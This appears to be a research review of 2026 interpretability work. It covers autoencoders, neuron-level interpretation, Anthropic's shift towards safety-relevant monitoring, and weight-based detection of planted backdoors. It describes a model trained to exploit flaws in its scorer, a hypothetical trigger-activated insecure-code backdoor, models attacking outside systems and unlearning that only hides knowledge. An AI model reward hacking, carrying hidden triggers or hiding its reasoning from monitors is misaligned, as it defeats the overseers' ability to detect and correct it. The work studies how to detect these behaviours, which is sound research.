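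In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, however, the text revealed more than the explanations. The model had written its suspicion in a short passage of a response thousands of tokens long, and the 50 samples mostly missed it. If such a passage is 60 tokens long, 50 random samples have about a 64 per cent chance of hitting it in a response of 3,000 tokens, but less than 10 per cent in one of 30,000. More samples would not have solved the problem completely, because even explanations from tokens right next to the passage didn't mention the suspicion. Longer reasoning therefore makes this kind of sampling less reliable and reading the whole text more useful.

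Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the autoencoder to an AI agent investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the autoencoder, the agent could find this root cause without seeing the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. But the autoencoder had started as a copy of the suspect model, so it began with some information about the flaws, and a version trained on a later layer didn't reveal the root cause. The autoencoder also helped when the agent could search all the training data, but not when the agent could search only the pretraining documents, where searching alone worked well.

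### Back to single neurons

In autumn 2026, several researchers questioned whether the field had ever needed dictionaries. The case for dictionaries began with neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's October essay argues that such neurons were misread. It attributes the cat-and-car neuron's responses to a V shape that both images share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which recounts an article in MIT Technology Review.

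Cammarata also retrained that image model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and the data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that made sense rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. In language models, Cammarata explains most apparently mixed neurons by gradual growth. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might conclude that the neuron detected two unrelated things.

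The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the experts chosen for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, token-by-token predictions of a neuron's strong activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching it off.

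Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, one about the writer of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The practical results were more modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons to detect harmful text without any training. These neurons usually beat keyword search but did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a developer with good labels still has reason to use a probe. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

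Some researchers doubt the larger claim. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since someone could understand most neurons individually and still have little idea how millions of them work together. The sparsity figure may also depend on the model. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent of the expert neurons in Qwen.

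### What readable neurons would save

If most neurons are understandable, researchers don't have to train a dictionary to interpret the MLP layers. They also don't have to run an encoder, because the model already computes its neurons' activations. For a network of GPT-3's shape, this would save the computation needed for dictionaries at every layer, which came to between 5 and 29 times the computation for training the model.

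There would also be far fewer neurons to label than dictionary latents. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, or 9.4 million poles if positive and negative activations count separately. A dictionary of 16 million latents for each of its 96 layers would bring the total to 1.5 billion latents. If a model of GPT-3's size processed 20 short passages for each pole, labelling every pole would take about 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. Checking each label on 1,000 passages would still take about as much computation as training GPT-3.

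These reductions apply to the work that grows with model size and help much less with long traces. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 expert neurons per layer for each token, so a trace of 30,000 tokens would contain 9.6 million strong activations in every layer, and researchers would still have to work out which ones mattered. Attention heads and the residual stream also need separate analysis, and either may be hard to interpret even if the neurons are easy to interpret.

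### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now works on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside more basic research on how models think and generalise.

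Google DeepMind had made a similar change of direction a year earlier because its dictionaries had performed worse than simpler methods. Anthropic changed direction because it was worried that one of the simplest methods, reading what the model writes, was getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and argues that this makes monitoring activations more urgent. Anthropic also had real incidents to investigate, including attacks by its models on outside computer systems. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which the trace may not record.

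### Behaviour nobody has seen yet

Text and activations both come from runs that have already happened. Suppose a model writes secure code unless the prompt contains a particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, so random testing is very unlikely to find the right one. Until someone finds it, every trace will look normal, and the activations may contain no sign of the hidden behaviour.

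testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this issue in reply to Goodfire. Part of the original purpose of mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate problems before they occurred, including in situations unlike the training data. A neuron's description summarises the text on which researchers have observed it, and may be wrong about anything else.

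The weights contain the hidden behaviour whether or not anyone has triggered it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and used the differences to find behaviours that researchers had planted, including backdoors like the one above. They also examined models from which dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity had supposedly been removed. Most of the removal methods they tested seemed to have only hidden the knowledge, which a test of the model's answers could easily miss. But comparing weights this way requires an earlier version of the model without the behaviour.

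Parameter decomposition tries to analyse the weights without such a comparison. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, from 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. Training adjusts the terms so that they add up to the original weights and the model needs as few of them as possible on any input. To test which terms an input needs, the method randomly weakens the others and checks that the output stays the same. These terms are parts of the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations that the computation produces.

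The decomposition has to be at least as large as the network. A matrix from one of GPT-3's MLP layers, with 12,288 rows and 49,152 columns, generally needs at least 12,288 terms, which together contain 25 per cent more numbers than the matrix. The 2025 experiments used toy networks, so they give little idea of how well the method would work at that size. The method also uses example inputs to decide which terms belong together and what they do. If none of the examples triggered a hidden backdoor, its terms would still be in the sum, but researchers might see only that the model never seemed to use them.

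The decomposition takes no more compute when the model reasons for longer, because the weights stay the same however many tokens it writes. But to find out which terms produced a particular answer, researchers would still have to run the model on the reasoning trace that led to it.
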